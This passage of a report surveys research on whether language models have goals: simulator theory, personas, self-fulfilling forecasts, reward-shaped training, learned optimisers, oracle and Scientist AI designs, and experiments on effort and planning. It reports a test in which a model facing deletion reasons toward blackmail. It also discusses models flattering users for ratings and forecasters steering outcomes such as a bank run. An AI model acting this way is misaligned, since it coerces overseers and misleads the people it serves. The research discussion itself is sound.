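Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, denies that these models are simulators. He argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The page's writer chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,633, but a model that has read only "8,633" has to factor it before it can predict "89". If the primes are much larger, the writer can still multiply them easily, but the model has no practical way to factor the product.

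An actress who knows you well may also guess which mistakes you would make and reproduce them on stage without being prone to them herself. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if a network that learned this harder task ended up thinking like people.

Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to assume that the network shares its characters' limits, since a model that writes a beginner's blunder may be able to find the better move. The argument doesn't show that the network has goals. If anything, it supports janus's separation of the model from its characters, because an actress is also distinct from her role. An actress has goals of her own, but the difficulty of prediction isn't evidence for or against the network having them. Commenters also complained that Yudkowsky's title makes a claim about networks, while his examples concern the task they are trained on.

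A critic who reviewed *Simulators* online used a similar example to argue that the network need not run any simulation inside. A hash is a code that anyone can compute from a message but practically nobody can turn back into the message. Somebody who posts a hash followed by its message started with the message and computed the hash from it, so a network could not predict the message by imagining the writer's steps in the order of the text. The critic also pointed out that film actors do much that is not simulation, such as studying the period in which the film is set.

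Other readers replied that *Simulators* makes no claim about the inside of the network. The text is what unfolds, through repeated sampling of the next token, and this report has used "simulator" in that sense from the start. The critic objected that nearly any system that runs step by step would then count as a simulator, including AlphaZero, a game-playing program that explores future positions. One reader answered that AlphaZero can't take the first twenty moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and continue playing like him.

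On this defence of the word, "simulation" describes only the repeated sampling, so calling the network a simulator is no evidence about whether it plans or pursues anything while it computes a single token. Anyone who concludes that the network has no goals has to rely instead on how developers trained it and on its even-handedness.

### Two chess programs

A 2025 analysis written for the AI Safety Camp research programme tries to distinguish agents, tools and simulators by the shortest good description of what each does. For an agent, this describes the results it brings about; for a tool, what it allows a user to do; and for a simulator, the patterns of whatever it models. The analysis also requires an agent to use means to achieve its ends, so water running downhill does not count as one.

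The paper explains the difference between an agent and a simulator with two chess programs. Developers train one to imitate grandmasters and the other, by reinforcement learning, to win. Both usually play strong moves. Suppose that in one position seven grandmasters in ten take a pawn and lose, while three find the winning move. An ideal imitator that draws its moves from its own predictions takes the pawn seven times in ten, and more training won't change this because its predictions are already correct. The program trained to win isn't rewarded for copying the mistake, so more training should make it less likely to take the pawn.

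The two programs may play identically in positions where every grandmaster finds the best move. The imitator also does well on behavioural tests of agency, since "it wants to win but has a grandmaster's weaknesses" predicts its moves. janus would say that a simulated grandmaster wants to win. Distinguishing the simulated grandmaster from the program adds little if the program only ever plays like a grandmaster, but it becomes useful when the same program plays like a beginner after a beginner's opening moves.

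An agent can also contain a simulator, as the robot arm's program does, whereas a base model is a simulator whose output may contain agents. According to the 2025 analysis, reinforcement learning makes language models behave more like the robot arm's program, an agent that uses a simulator.

They expect the difference to be measurable, because a simulator should produce characters with unrelated goals, while an agent should have a single coherent goal. But a reader pointed out that, after heavy reinforcement learning, a model that is an agent may look just like a model that simulates one, and they agreed that the two can often be hard to tell apart. The variety of characters was the main behavioural evidence that the goals were not the network's own. Training a model to speak as the same character almost everywhere removes that evidence, whether the model is an agent or a simulator.

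### Agents and depictions of agents

*Simulators* describes a prompt that casts the model as a smuggler who has to take radioactive material across several guarded borders. The model works out whom to contact, whom to bribe and how to get a visa. The smuggler could still be an agent even if it lasts only two pages, just as a man who decides to cross the road but dies before he can do so has still made a decision.

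It matters more whether the plan affects what the smuggler does. Suppose the user adds a sentence in which the border guard refuses her bribe. If she then falls back on the visa, the plan is guiding her actions, and she has some of the organisation of an agent. If she just appears on the other side of the border, the text describes a successful plan, but no planning produced that success.

This is hard to check in a story, because the model usually writes the guard as well as the smuggler. Her bribe may work only because bribes tend to work in such stories. A conversation with a real user or a task with real software is a better test, because the model cannot make a plan succeed just by writing that it did.

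Some philosophers think that talk of a chatbot's goals is only a useful fiction. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains chatbots in terms of make-believe. Children similarly talk about what a teddy bear wants. But a child decides what the bear does next, while a chatbot's user has to wait to find out what it does, so anyone who treats the chatbot's goals as make-believe still has to explain why its behaviour fits them.

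Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention, which language models cannot plausibly have. If so, the smuggler's sentence "I'll bribe the guard" has no literal meaning, though it still affects which tokens follow. Functionalists and Searle already disagree about whether a state that only has effects of this kind could be an intention.

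One character may also play another. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that an ordinary chatbot asked to play Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, while a model pushed much deeper into the role does not refuse them. In the ordinary chatbot, the assistant's values prevail when they conflict with Voldemort's, which is a reason to think that the assistant's aims guide its conduct and Voldemort's are only depicted.

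### The network, the conversation or the persona

If some of these goals are more than depictions, something must have them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers argues that we talk to a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if people can interpret its behaviour as if it had the belief, whether or not it does. Chalmers ties the quasi-agent to the thread of a single conversation rather than to the network or the hardware. In his view, the network behaves too differently in different conversations to have one coherent set of desires. The hardware can change within a conversation, since a computer in New York may produce one reply and a computer in Texas the next, and each also serves many other users. He compares the quasi-agent to an online shopping cart, which remains one cart even if several computers maintain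 it.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the continuity within a conversation is an illusion. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he holds that little besides the transcript connects one step with the next. They reply that the network also stores intermediate results for each token and looks them up later. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction made at token 101 can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Their reply shows a great deal of continuity, but the number of links does not show that any of it amounts to a continuing goal.

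When a company switches models mid-conversation, the new model cannot use these stored results and has to build its own from the transcript. A plan that the old model had stored but not yet written down may be lost, so Beckmann and Butlin prefer to count one model's part in a conversation as the individual, rather than the whole thread.

They add two further candidates based on personas, which they define as stable characters, with broadly coherent values, that a model can return to. One candidate is a persona's part in a single conversation. The other is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona wherever it appears. The candidates give different counts of how many holders of goals there are:

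| Candidate | Same assistant in two conversations | Persona changes during a conversation | New model takes over a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | One | One | Two |
| The conversation thread | Two | One | One |
| One model's part in a conversation | Two | One | Two |
| A persona's part in a conversation | Two | Two | Two |
| A persona across a model's conversations | One | Two | Two |

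Beckmann and Butlin treat only the last three rows as serious candidates and do not choose among them. The last has the odd consequence that a single mind could believe one thing in one conversation and, at the same moment, the opposite in another. They compare this to a person whose beliefs change over time, though that person can remember the earlier belief, whereas no information passes between the two conversations.

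Their case for personas draws on an experiment by Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a pattern of activity inside a model that tracks how much it prefers a task. The pattern is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email when the model has its usual assistant persona, but it becomes strong for phishing when the model has an "evil" persona. The measured preference changes with the persona, as we would expect from janus's argument, although finding one such pattern doesn't rule out other preferences elsewhere in the network.

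Beckmann and Butlin also ran two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B, an openly available model, using a conversation in which it had gradually come to speak as a conscious being. In the first, they kept the transcript the same but edited the stored results for the model's own earlier words, shifting them towards the usual assistant. They asked "who are you?" ten times with the edit and ten times without it. The model called itself a language model every time with the edit and a ghost in the machine every time without it, so the character depended on more than the visible text. The second experiment suggested that a persona is active only while the model writes, and that the same internal measure tracks the user while the model reads the user's messages. If that is right, the persona either exists only intermittently or persists as a readiness to return. Both results are preliminary and come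 from one model.

A critic can say that a persona is just a personality, and that an individual can survive a change of personality. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, became impulsive and rude after an iron rod went through his head, yet people usually regard him as the same man. A new persona likewise has access to everything the model stored under the old one. A commenter on the blog pauldfr suspects that people talk of personas because they mistakenly look for a single set of beliefs and desires for the whole model, when each conversation should have its own.

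Attributing separate beliefs and desires to each conversation works well for an assistant with one user, but not for the player and the guard, whose opposed goals occur in the same conversation. The conversation is no better a candidate than the network for having both goals. Personas do not obviously help either, because Beckmann and Butlin distinguish them from the many passing roles a model can play. If the player and the guard have goals at all, each must have them as a character, and all five candidates are larger than a single character.

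The idea that one persona spans many conversations also requires personas to be clearly separate. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study in which three open models each played 275 roles. In one model, four dimensions captured 70% of the variation in internal activity between roles, though another needed nineteen. But a small number of dimensions doesn't show that personas are separate, because roles could vary continuously along them. Better evidence comes from models that tend to settle into the assistant or the "evil" persona and are hard to shift out of it.

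If further training left a model with only the assistant persona, this last candidate would amount to one mind per model. The model might still write the guard's lines, but only as the assistant pretending to be the guard. Writing for both sides would then no longer show that the model had no side of its own.

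## How a simulator could come to pursue an aim

The argument that a base model has no goals of its own depends on three conditions: developers fix its training text in advance, they reward only prediction, and the network ends up doing only what they reward. Any of these can fail. A model's output can end up in the text it later learns from, developers add rewards for other things, and a network might learn to pursue something nobody rewarded.

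### Predictions that change what they predict

In Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a company builds a machine that learns to predict whatever people ask about by reducing its errors. An intern worries that people will act on the predictions, so the machine could reduce its errors by making self-fulfilling ones. The characters argue over whether it could learn to influence people even though nobody designed it to.

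A small calculation shows why the intern has a point. Suppose that an event's chance is always exactly what the machine announces. Its score is the logarithm of the probability that it gave to whatever then happens, which is also the score that developers use to train language models. If it announces 0.5, its expected score is

$$0.5\ln 0.5+0.5\ln 0.5=-0.69$$

and if it announces 0.95, its expected score is

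$$0.95\ln 0.95+0.05\ln 0.05=-0.20$$

Both announcements are honest, since each comes true as stated, but 0.95 scores better than 0.5, so a machine that takes account of what its announcement causes will choose 0.95. It would do just as well with 0.05, because the score depends only on how easy the outcome is to predict, not on whether the event happens.

A machine that only matches the data has no such preference. It takes the event's chance as given and looks for the announcement that matches it. When the chance is 0.5, announcing 0.95 would lower its score to −1.52, so it stays at 0.5. It likewise stays at 0.95 when the chance is 0.95.

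Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied the general case. In their example, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is *p*, the actual chance of a run is

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The forecast comes true as stated at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, which are called fixed points. Applying the logarithmic score to this formula gives the following results:

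| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.33 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | −0.25 |

An AI that maximised its expected score would announce a probability of about 0.97. This would exaggerate the danger and nearly guarantee the collapse of a bank that would have had a 90% chance of surviving if the AI had announced 0.1.

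The problem extends beyond the bank example and logarithmic scoring. Oesterheld and colleagues study scoring rules that make honesty the uniquely best policy when forecasts don't influence the outcome. They prove that every such rule sometimes makes a dishonest announcement best when forecasts do have influence, even though exactly one honest announcement exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best announcement is almost never exactly honest. For forecasts with only two outcomes, they find scoring rules that keep the error as small as anyone likes, but these rules make accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can keep the error that small.

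These proofs apply to a forecaster that maximises its score while accounting for its own influence, and they don't show that training produces one. A forecaster might instead repeatedly adjust its announcement to match what happened. If it starts at 0.7, the actual chance is 0.72, so it moves to 0.72 and keeps rising until it settles at 0.9. If it starts at 0.5, it drifts down to 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the fixed point it reaches depends on accidents such as where it started. So a forecaster can help ruin a bank without having any aim that the ruin serves.

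A predictor can approach a fixed point, a prediction that would come true if announced, without publishing anything along the way. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a predictor that models another predictor, which models another, and so on. If each one works out what would happen after the one it models announced its prediction, every layer comes closer to a fixed point. The predictor doesn't need to recognise that any of the predictors it models is itself.

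### Whether training rewards influence

A base model is trained to match data in this way, so it gets no reward for influencing what it reads next. A reader of *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gave an example. Suppose a model has to predict the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89. Each number is the sum of the two before it, so a note of the ninth number, 34, would make the second prediction easier. The model could leave itself one by writing 55.0000000000034. But in training, the model reads the true text, "55", before it predicts the next number. The note would be lost, and the odd answer would only make the first prediction worse.

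The essay calls this kind of training "consequence-blind" but adds that the description no longer fully applies when language models wrote some of the training text. It is unclear what a model should predict when the correct prediction depends on its own prediction.

A learner can also have an incentive to change its data without acting on that incentive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a system that recommends content and is scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. It could improve its score by learning about its users or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner doesn't act on it, and warns that a change in the training method can make the learner start to. For example, a company might train twenty recommenders, each only to predict the next click, and keep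 the one with the best record after a year. That choice favours any recommender that happens to have made its users more predictable, even though none was rewarded for this in training.

The researcher Jan Kulveit thinks language models are moving towards a closed loop of this kind. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, which presents mostly his ideas, borrows from active inference, a theory of how brains work. On this theory, a creature can reduce the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses by changing its predictions or by changing the world. Someone who expects a picture to hang straight and sees it crooked can change the expectation or straighten the picture. Training a language model corrects its predictions. The model's output also changes the world of text, because people post it online, pick up ideas from it and carry out its plans.

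In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit concludes that language models otherwise fit the theory but lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. Continual training, internet access, or training each new model on text that includes its predecessors' output would tighten the loop. Kulveit considers it close to obvious that models already affect the world of text, is moderately certain that the loop will close, and calls the consequences speculative. In the essay's main example, a model produces an unusually clear explanation of a formula. Students learn it and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next round of training strengthens whatever computation produced it. Kulveit denies that this would mean the model wants anything.

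That denial seems right, since a catchy tune spreads because people repeat it, even though the tune has no aim of spreading. The pressure is also weak as long as there are few rounds of training and most of the text comes from other sources. But the loop rewards influence, which ordinary training on old text does not, so it removes one reason for thinking that a predictor could never learn to seek influence.

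*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (July 2026) tries to define goals for a system that only predicts. It defines an action as a belief, such as "I will pick up that glass of water", that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. It defines a goal as a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will have had a drink". "The sun will rise" is not a goal, because it doesn't depend on what the predictor does.

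This definition requires neither a reward nor a utility function, but it cannot separate goals from side effects. Bratman's bomber attacks a munitions factory believing that the children next door will die. Their deaths depend on his action, so by this definition they are one of his goals. The essay acknowledges that the definition also leaves out some goals. For example, a young athlete may have the goal of winning an Olympic medal while thinking that she probably never will.

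### Rewards on top of prediction

Reinforcement learning rewards results directly. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the base model, which discourages outputs that earn a reward but no longer resemble sensible text. Training then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[r(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

where *x* is an output, *r*(*x*) is its reward, π₀ is the base model and π is the new one. The number β sets how heavily the penalty counts. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the best possible policy for β = 1, and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives it for any β:

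$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

*Z* rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a base model answers a customer's question evasively nine times in ten and helpfully otherwise, and only the helpful reply earns a reward.

| | Evasive reply | Helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 |
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Best policy at β = 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
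| Best policy at β = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Best policy at β = 0.1 | less than 0.001 | more than 0.999 |

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model's probabilities as the prior and the reward as new evidence. Outputs with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the base model, and an output that the base model could never produce remains impossible. This suggests that reinforcement learning only selects a character the base model could already simulate, such as a helpful respondent. The reward works like an extra line of text that identifies this character as the one who will answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses this as a hypothesis about models trained on human ratings.

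The formula is proven only for the best policy, which training may never reach, so the hypothesis about what real training does is still a conjecture. *Conditioning Predictive Models* acknowledges that such results are only suggestive in practice, and notes that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the base model.

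Even a perfect match with the formula wouldn't show that training had only selected a character. For any policy π that produces only outputs the base model π₀ could produce, setting the reward to β times the logarithm of π(*x*)/π₀(*x*) makes the formula yield exactly that policy. The formula therefore fits a program that searches for winning chess moves as well as it fits a patient teacher or a swindler.

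The size of β matters too. At β = 0.001, a reward of 1 multiplies an output's probability by about 10⁴³⁴ before rescaling. The rewarded output would then dominate even if the base model had given it one chance in 10⁴⁰⁰. The base model contained such an output only in the trivial sense that it gives every possible output some probability.

Selecting among simulated outputs is also compatible with planning. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* connects its derivation to "control as inference", a method that finds good actions by assuming success and inferring what must have led to it. For example, a simulator could write plausible drives from home to the station on the road map used earlier for Dijkstra's method. If somebody keeps only the drives that take 13 minutes, the only route left is the one past the mill, the bridge and the church, which Dijkstra's method finds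 by search. We can describe this result as a simulated driver who knows the roads or as a planner that found the shortest path.

The two descriptions lead to different predictions about situations that training didn't cover. Suppose developers reward answers that users rate highly. If this has selected a character who likes to help, we should expect the model to stay honest even when a flattering lie would get a better rating. If it has produced a system that pursues ratings, we should expect the model to tell the lie, and to look for ways to raise its ratings whichever character it is playing. The trick with the Fibonacci numbers would also become useful to such a system, because in reinforcement learning the model reads its own earlier output and could leave itself notes that help it reach the reward later.

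*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* offers evidence that heavily trained models are still predictors. It cites Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often recognised that a scenario was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. In one scenario, where an AI about to be deleted holds material for blackmail, the model reasoned that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". The essay infers that the model was continuing the story in the most coherent way and had no stable preference about blackmail.

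The essay suggests that the model misbehaves when it takes the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation in which people expect bad behaviour, and holds back when it suspects a trap. A system with the stable aim of giving testers what they want would do the same, so this explanation fits about as well as the idea that the model is continuing a story coherently. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would need a case where the most coherent continuation differs from what the testers seem to want.

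### A search that training produces

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a different possibility, that training could produce a network that is itself an optimiser. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is also a search of this kind. They compare it to evolution, which favoured whatever led to more descendants and produced people who make plans, often for things other than having descendants.

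They give reasons why training might favour such a network. Fixed responses work only in situations like those in training, while a search can find a response to a new situation. A search procedure may also take up less of the network than all the responses it replaces. These reasons make the idea plausible, but nobody has used them to show that a given network will learn to search. The hypothesis about a new aim also requires the search to have an objective that differs from what training rewarded. Such an objective could go unnoticed, like that of the mouse that follows the lamp above the cheese.

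Training on prediction alone can reward some search. As *How LLMs are and are not myopic* observes, predicting a strong player's next chess move probably involves working out the replies several moves ahead. But the text would set the target of that search, much as a driver sets a route planner's destination. If the text switched sides, the simulator would search for good moves for the opponent. A search would give the simulator an aim only if the target stayed the same whatever the text described.

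Text prediction gives no obvious reason for a network to develop a fixed target. A network that predicted text as a means to something else would need extra machinery, yet it would score the same as an equally accurate network that only predicted, so a good training score can't rule it out. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* accepts that consequence-blind training could produce a network that is not consequence-blind, but considers this less likely with prediction than with other training goals. Reinforcement learning on long tasks gives a better reason for a fixed target, since a network that always searches for whatever earns reward could do well on many tasks with the same machinery. Experiments are needed to find out how much real networks search at all.

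### Predictors designed to have no aim

Several researchers have tried to block these routes by design. Much of this work concerns "oracles", AIs that only answer questions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) credits a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke with first raising the worry about oracles whose predictions affect outcomes. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a counterfactual oracle. A random device occasionally prevents anyone from reading the oracle's answer, and the oracle earns a score only on those occasions. Its best policy is therefore to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

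In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 5% without a forecast. The oracle announces 0.05 and gains nothing by frightening depositors. If the newspaper publishes the forecast, the formula above gives an actual chance of about 8.5%, so removing the incentive makes the forecast somewhat inaccurate. The inaccuracy is greater when an answer has more influence. For example, an oracle asked how many people will follow its advice would have to predict how many will follow advice that nobody has seen.

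*Joint Scoring Rules* is about predictors that advise on a choice. Suppose a company can launch product A, which has a 50% chance of success, or product B, which has a 5% chance. It gets a prediction for each from one predictor, launches the more promising product, and scores the predictor on the result. Honest predictions lead the company to launch A and earn an expected score of −0.69. If the predictor instead gives A only a 1% chance, the company launches B, the expected score rises to −0.20, and the company never tests the prediction about A. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that the company can't rely on a single predictor scored this way to guide it to the best choice.

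As a remedy, *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes using two predictors and giving each its own score minus its rival's. If both are honest, each gets zero whichever product the company launches, so neither gains by steering the company towards the predictable one. If one misreports its prediction about A and the company launches A because it trusts the more optimistic report, that predictor's expected score before subtraction is −2.31, compared with −0.69 for its rival.

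Both designs change what a predictor is rewarded for, but they don't remove an aim it has picked up in some other way. A counterfactual oracle that already aimed to cause a bank run might give up some accuracy on the few locked answers to influence the readers of all the others.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues make a more ambitious proposal, which they call Scientist AI. The system would explain observations and answer questions with stated degrees of uncertainty, and would not imitate people or try to please them. This is meant to avoid a weakness of base models, which learn from human writing and so can simulate people with aims. To keep agency from emerging, the researchers propose using a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the world, or restricting the system to questions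 about counterfactual situations. They hope it could help with research, including on how to build more capable AI safely, and act as a check on AI agents that other people build.

Using a Scientist AI to check an agent's actions brings back the problem of where an agent begins and ends. If the Scientist AI estimates the chance that the agent's next action will do harm, and software blocks the action whenever the estimate is too high, then the estimates affect what happens. The agent, the predictor and the software together respond to obstacles and steer towards harmless results. The predictor needn't have an aim as a result, just as the thermometer inside a thermostat doesn't have one. But training the predictor on how well the whole system performed would create an incentive to bias the estimates.

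Gwern's economic argument against tools also applies here, because the owner of a good predictor will often profit by letting a program act on its answers. The design can keep the predictor free of aims only while its owners want this, so the proposal is partly an appeal to developers and governments to invest in this approach.

### Whose aim it is

Suppose that one of these processes has given a network a lasting aim, such as getting high ratings from users. The trainers may not share that aim, even though they chose the ratings. They wanted good answers and used ratings to measure them, so a network that flatters users to get high ratings is doing something they didn't want. In the example of the bank, nobody wanted a run. The newspaper wanted accurate forecasts, but the score rewards certainty, which created an incentive to cause a run.

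An aim can also outlast the wishes that produced it. Imagine a man who became a doctor because his mother insisted. She later regrets it, but he goes on treating patients and finds new ways to do so when his clinic closes. The aim is now his, even though it came from her. Likewise, if the trainers changed their minds but left the network alone, it would go on seeking high ratings. A state of the network guides its behaviour, and the trainers' wishes only help to explain how that state arose.

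By this standard, a forecaster that merely matches data has no aim, because it drifts to 0.1 as readily as to 0.9, depending on where it starts. A forecaster that works out which announcement will score best is a better candidate for having one, as long as it would change its announcement if readers began to react differently. After reinforcement learning, the aim of getting high ratings belongs to the assistant character if the network pursues it only while writing as the assistant, and to the network if it does so whichever character it is writing as. A learned search with a fixed target would be the clearest case of a network having its own aim, but this route has the least evidence behind it.

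Some philosophers set further conditions. Dung argues that acting for reasons requires reflecting on them, and Formosa and colleagues require something like an organism's need to keep itself alive. A network that loses nothing when its ratings fall doesn't meet the second condition and may not meet the first. Anyone who accepts either condition can deny that the aim is the network's own, but that doesn't make it the trainers' aim, since they may be trying to remove it.

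## Experiments on planning and goals in trained networks

Engineers wrote the robot arm's program to compare movements, and anyone can find the comparison in its code. A language model's inner workings come from training, so researchers have to discover by experiment whether they include anything similar. Some researchers give a model a task and compare what it achieves with what its abilities would allow. Others record the activity inside a network, look for traces of a future step, and alter those traces to see whether the output changes.

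### Ability and effort

A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may lack the ability to build a better one, or it may have the ability and not use it. A test that only scores success cannot distinguish these cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

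$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here *R* is the result on the task, and 𝔼 is an average over many attempts. "Random" means choosing actions by chance, and "full" means making full use of the model's abilities. A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it did as well as it could.

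The tests use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Two blocks chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 centimetres, and the two tallest average 17.5. Suppose also that the model should be able to average 17 despite its usual measuring errors. If its towers average only 16.5, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. If they averaged 17, it would score 1, even though it sometimes picked the wrong blocks.

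Everitt and colleagues wanted to find out what a model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. They tested each ability separately, recorded the errors, and then simulated a builder that made the same errors but otherwise always chose the best option.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks, with noisy readings, and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating the height of a block |
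| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Build those two towers despite random slips and distracting text | The same three, and building a specified pair of towers |
| Combined | Do all this without being told the heights | All of the above |

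The experiments tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of a full score on at least some tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest, and their shortfall on the information-gathering and combined tasks was small enough to be due to chance. Several models got full scores for cognitive effort. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

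Models usually lost points by measuring too little. All of them measured each block fewer times when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure each one several times, and went ahead without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, taller than any block in the test.

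Long conversations can make language models perform worse, so Everitt and colleagues also led the Gemini models through the separate steps within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the undivided task, so length alone did not explain their weaker performance on that task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o showed a different gap between ability and use. They were almost perfect at building specified towers, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan them.

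Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the information-gathering task when instructed to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. The effect was largest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its measuring ability should have allowed.

The method assumes that a model understands how the steps fit together, since otherwise a low score could reflect poor planning. Everitt and colleagues found that models nearly always understood this, though some needed a hint that their first idea for dividing the blocks might not be the best. The test covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score could also reflect a competing goal. For example, developers may have trained a model to finish quickly or keep its answers short, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal well.

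A simulated character could pass this test. A model writing as a conscientious builder will request more measurements than one writing as a bored builder. Telling the model that its answer doesn't matter may lower the model's own effort, or it may only make the model more likely to write as a bored builder. Both explanations fit the stable ranking, because each model played much the same assistant in all four tasks. Researchers could check by having one model play several characters and measuring each character's ability and effort separately. If effort varied widely while ability stayed the same, the score would describe the character better than the network.

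### What counts as evidence of a plan

Researchers who look inside a network often use a probe, a small program trained to guess some fact from the network's activity. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that a network hasn't necessarily planned a word just because a probe can guess it in advance. They give the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its later outputs even though counting in twos requires no planning.

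Under one definition, a plan must meet two conditions. The network must represent a future word or idea in a way that causes it to produce that word or idea later, and the same representation must also cause it to write something beforehand that prepares for it. Suppose a model has just read "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". Erasing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin", but the model will still write "is" first, because "is" follows whatever the capital may be. The representation therefore meets only the first condition. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires that suppressing the representation of a future word also change words that come before it.

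A network shows evidence of planning if it represents a future step and altering that representation changes what the network does now. This test uses the same logic as the adaptation test for agents, except that the experimenter changes a state inside the system instead of what its actions lead to. This evidence doesn't show whether the system is aware of its plan or whether the plan serves a lasting aim.

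### A planned rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found evidence that met both conditions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had trained a second network to break the model's activity down into "features", patterns that each respond to one recognisable thing. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

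When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed both the rhyme and the wording that led up to it. They also inserted the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

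This is more like an intention than anything in the robot arm, since the model represents an end and chooses words that lead to it. But a person who has decided on "rabbit" has ruled out "habit", while the model still had both words active at the line break. The experiment shows that the model prepared for likely endings, but not that it had settled on one and would resist reconsidering it.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that the Anthropic study relied on a small number of examples from a model that outsiders cannot inspect. They used a simpler method on 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token. A model given a line ending in "brick"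 then tended to finish the couplet with a word like "rain". In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

Maar and colleagues tested whether the words before a rhyme made that rhyme more likely. They removed the last word from the second line of each couplet and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first. One such line, "And stood for years, enduring every", had originally ended in "trick". All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would explain, so the earlier words must have had this effect. This was true of base models as well as models with further training, which suggests that learning to predict text can be enough to produce some planning.

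Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion about the Qwen-3 models. They found clear signs of planning over one or two words. The 14-billion-parameter model usually continued "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", as "accountant" requires, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Erasing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in models that had written "a" often corrected the article.

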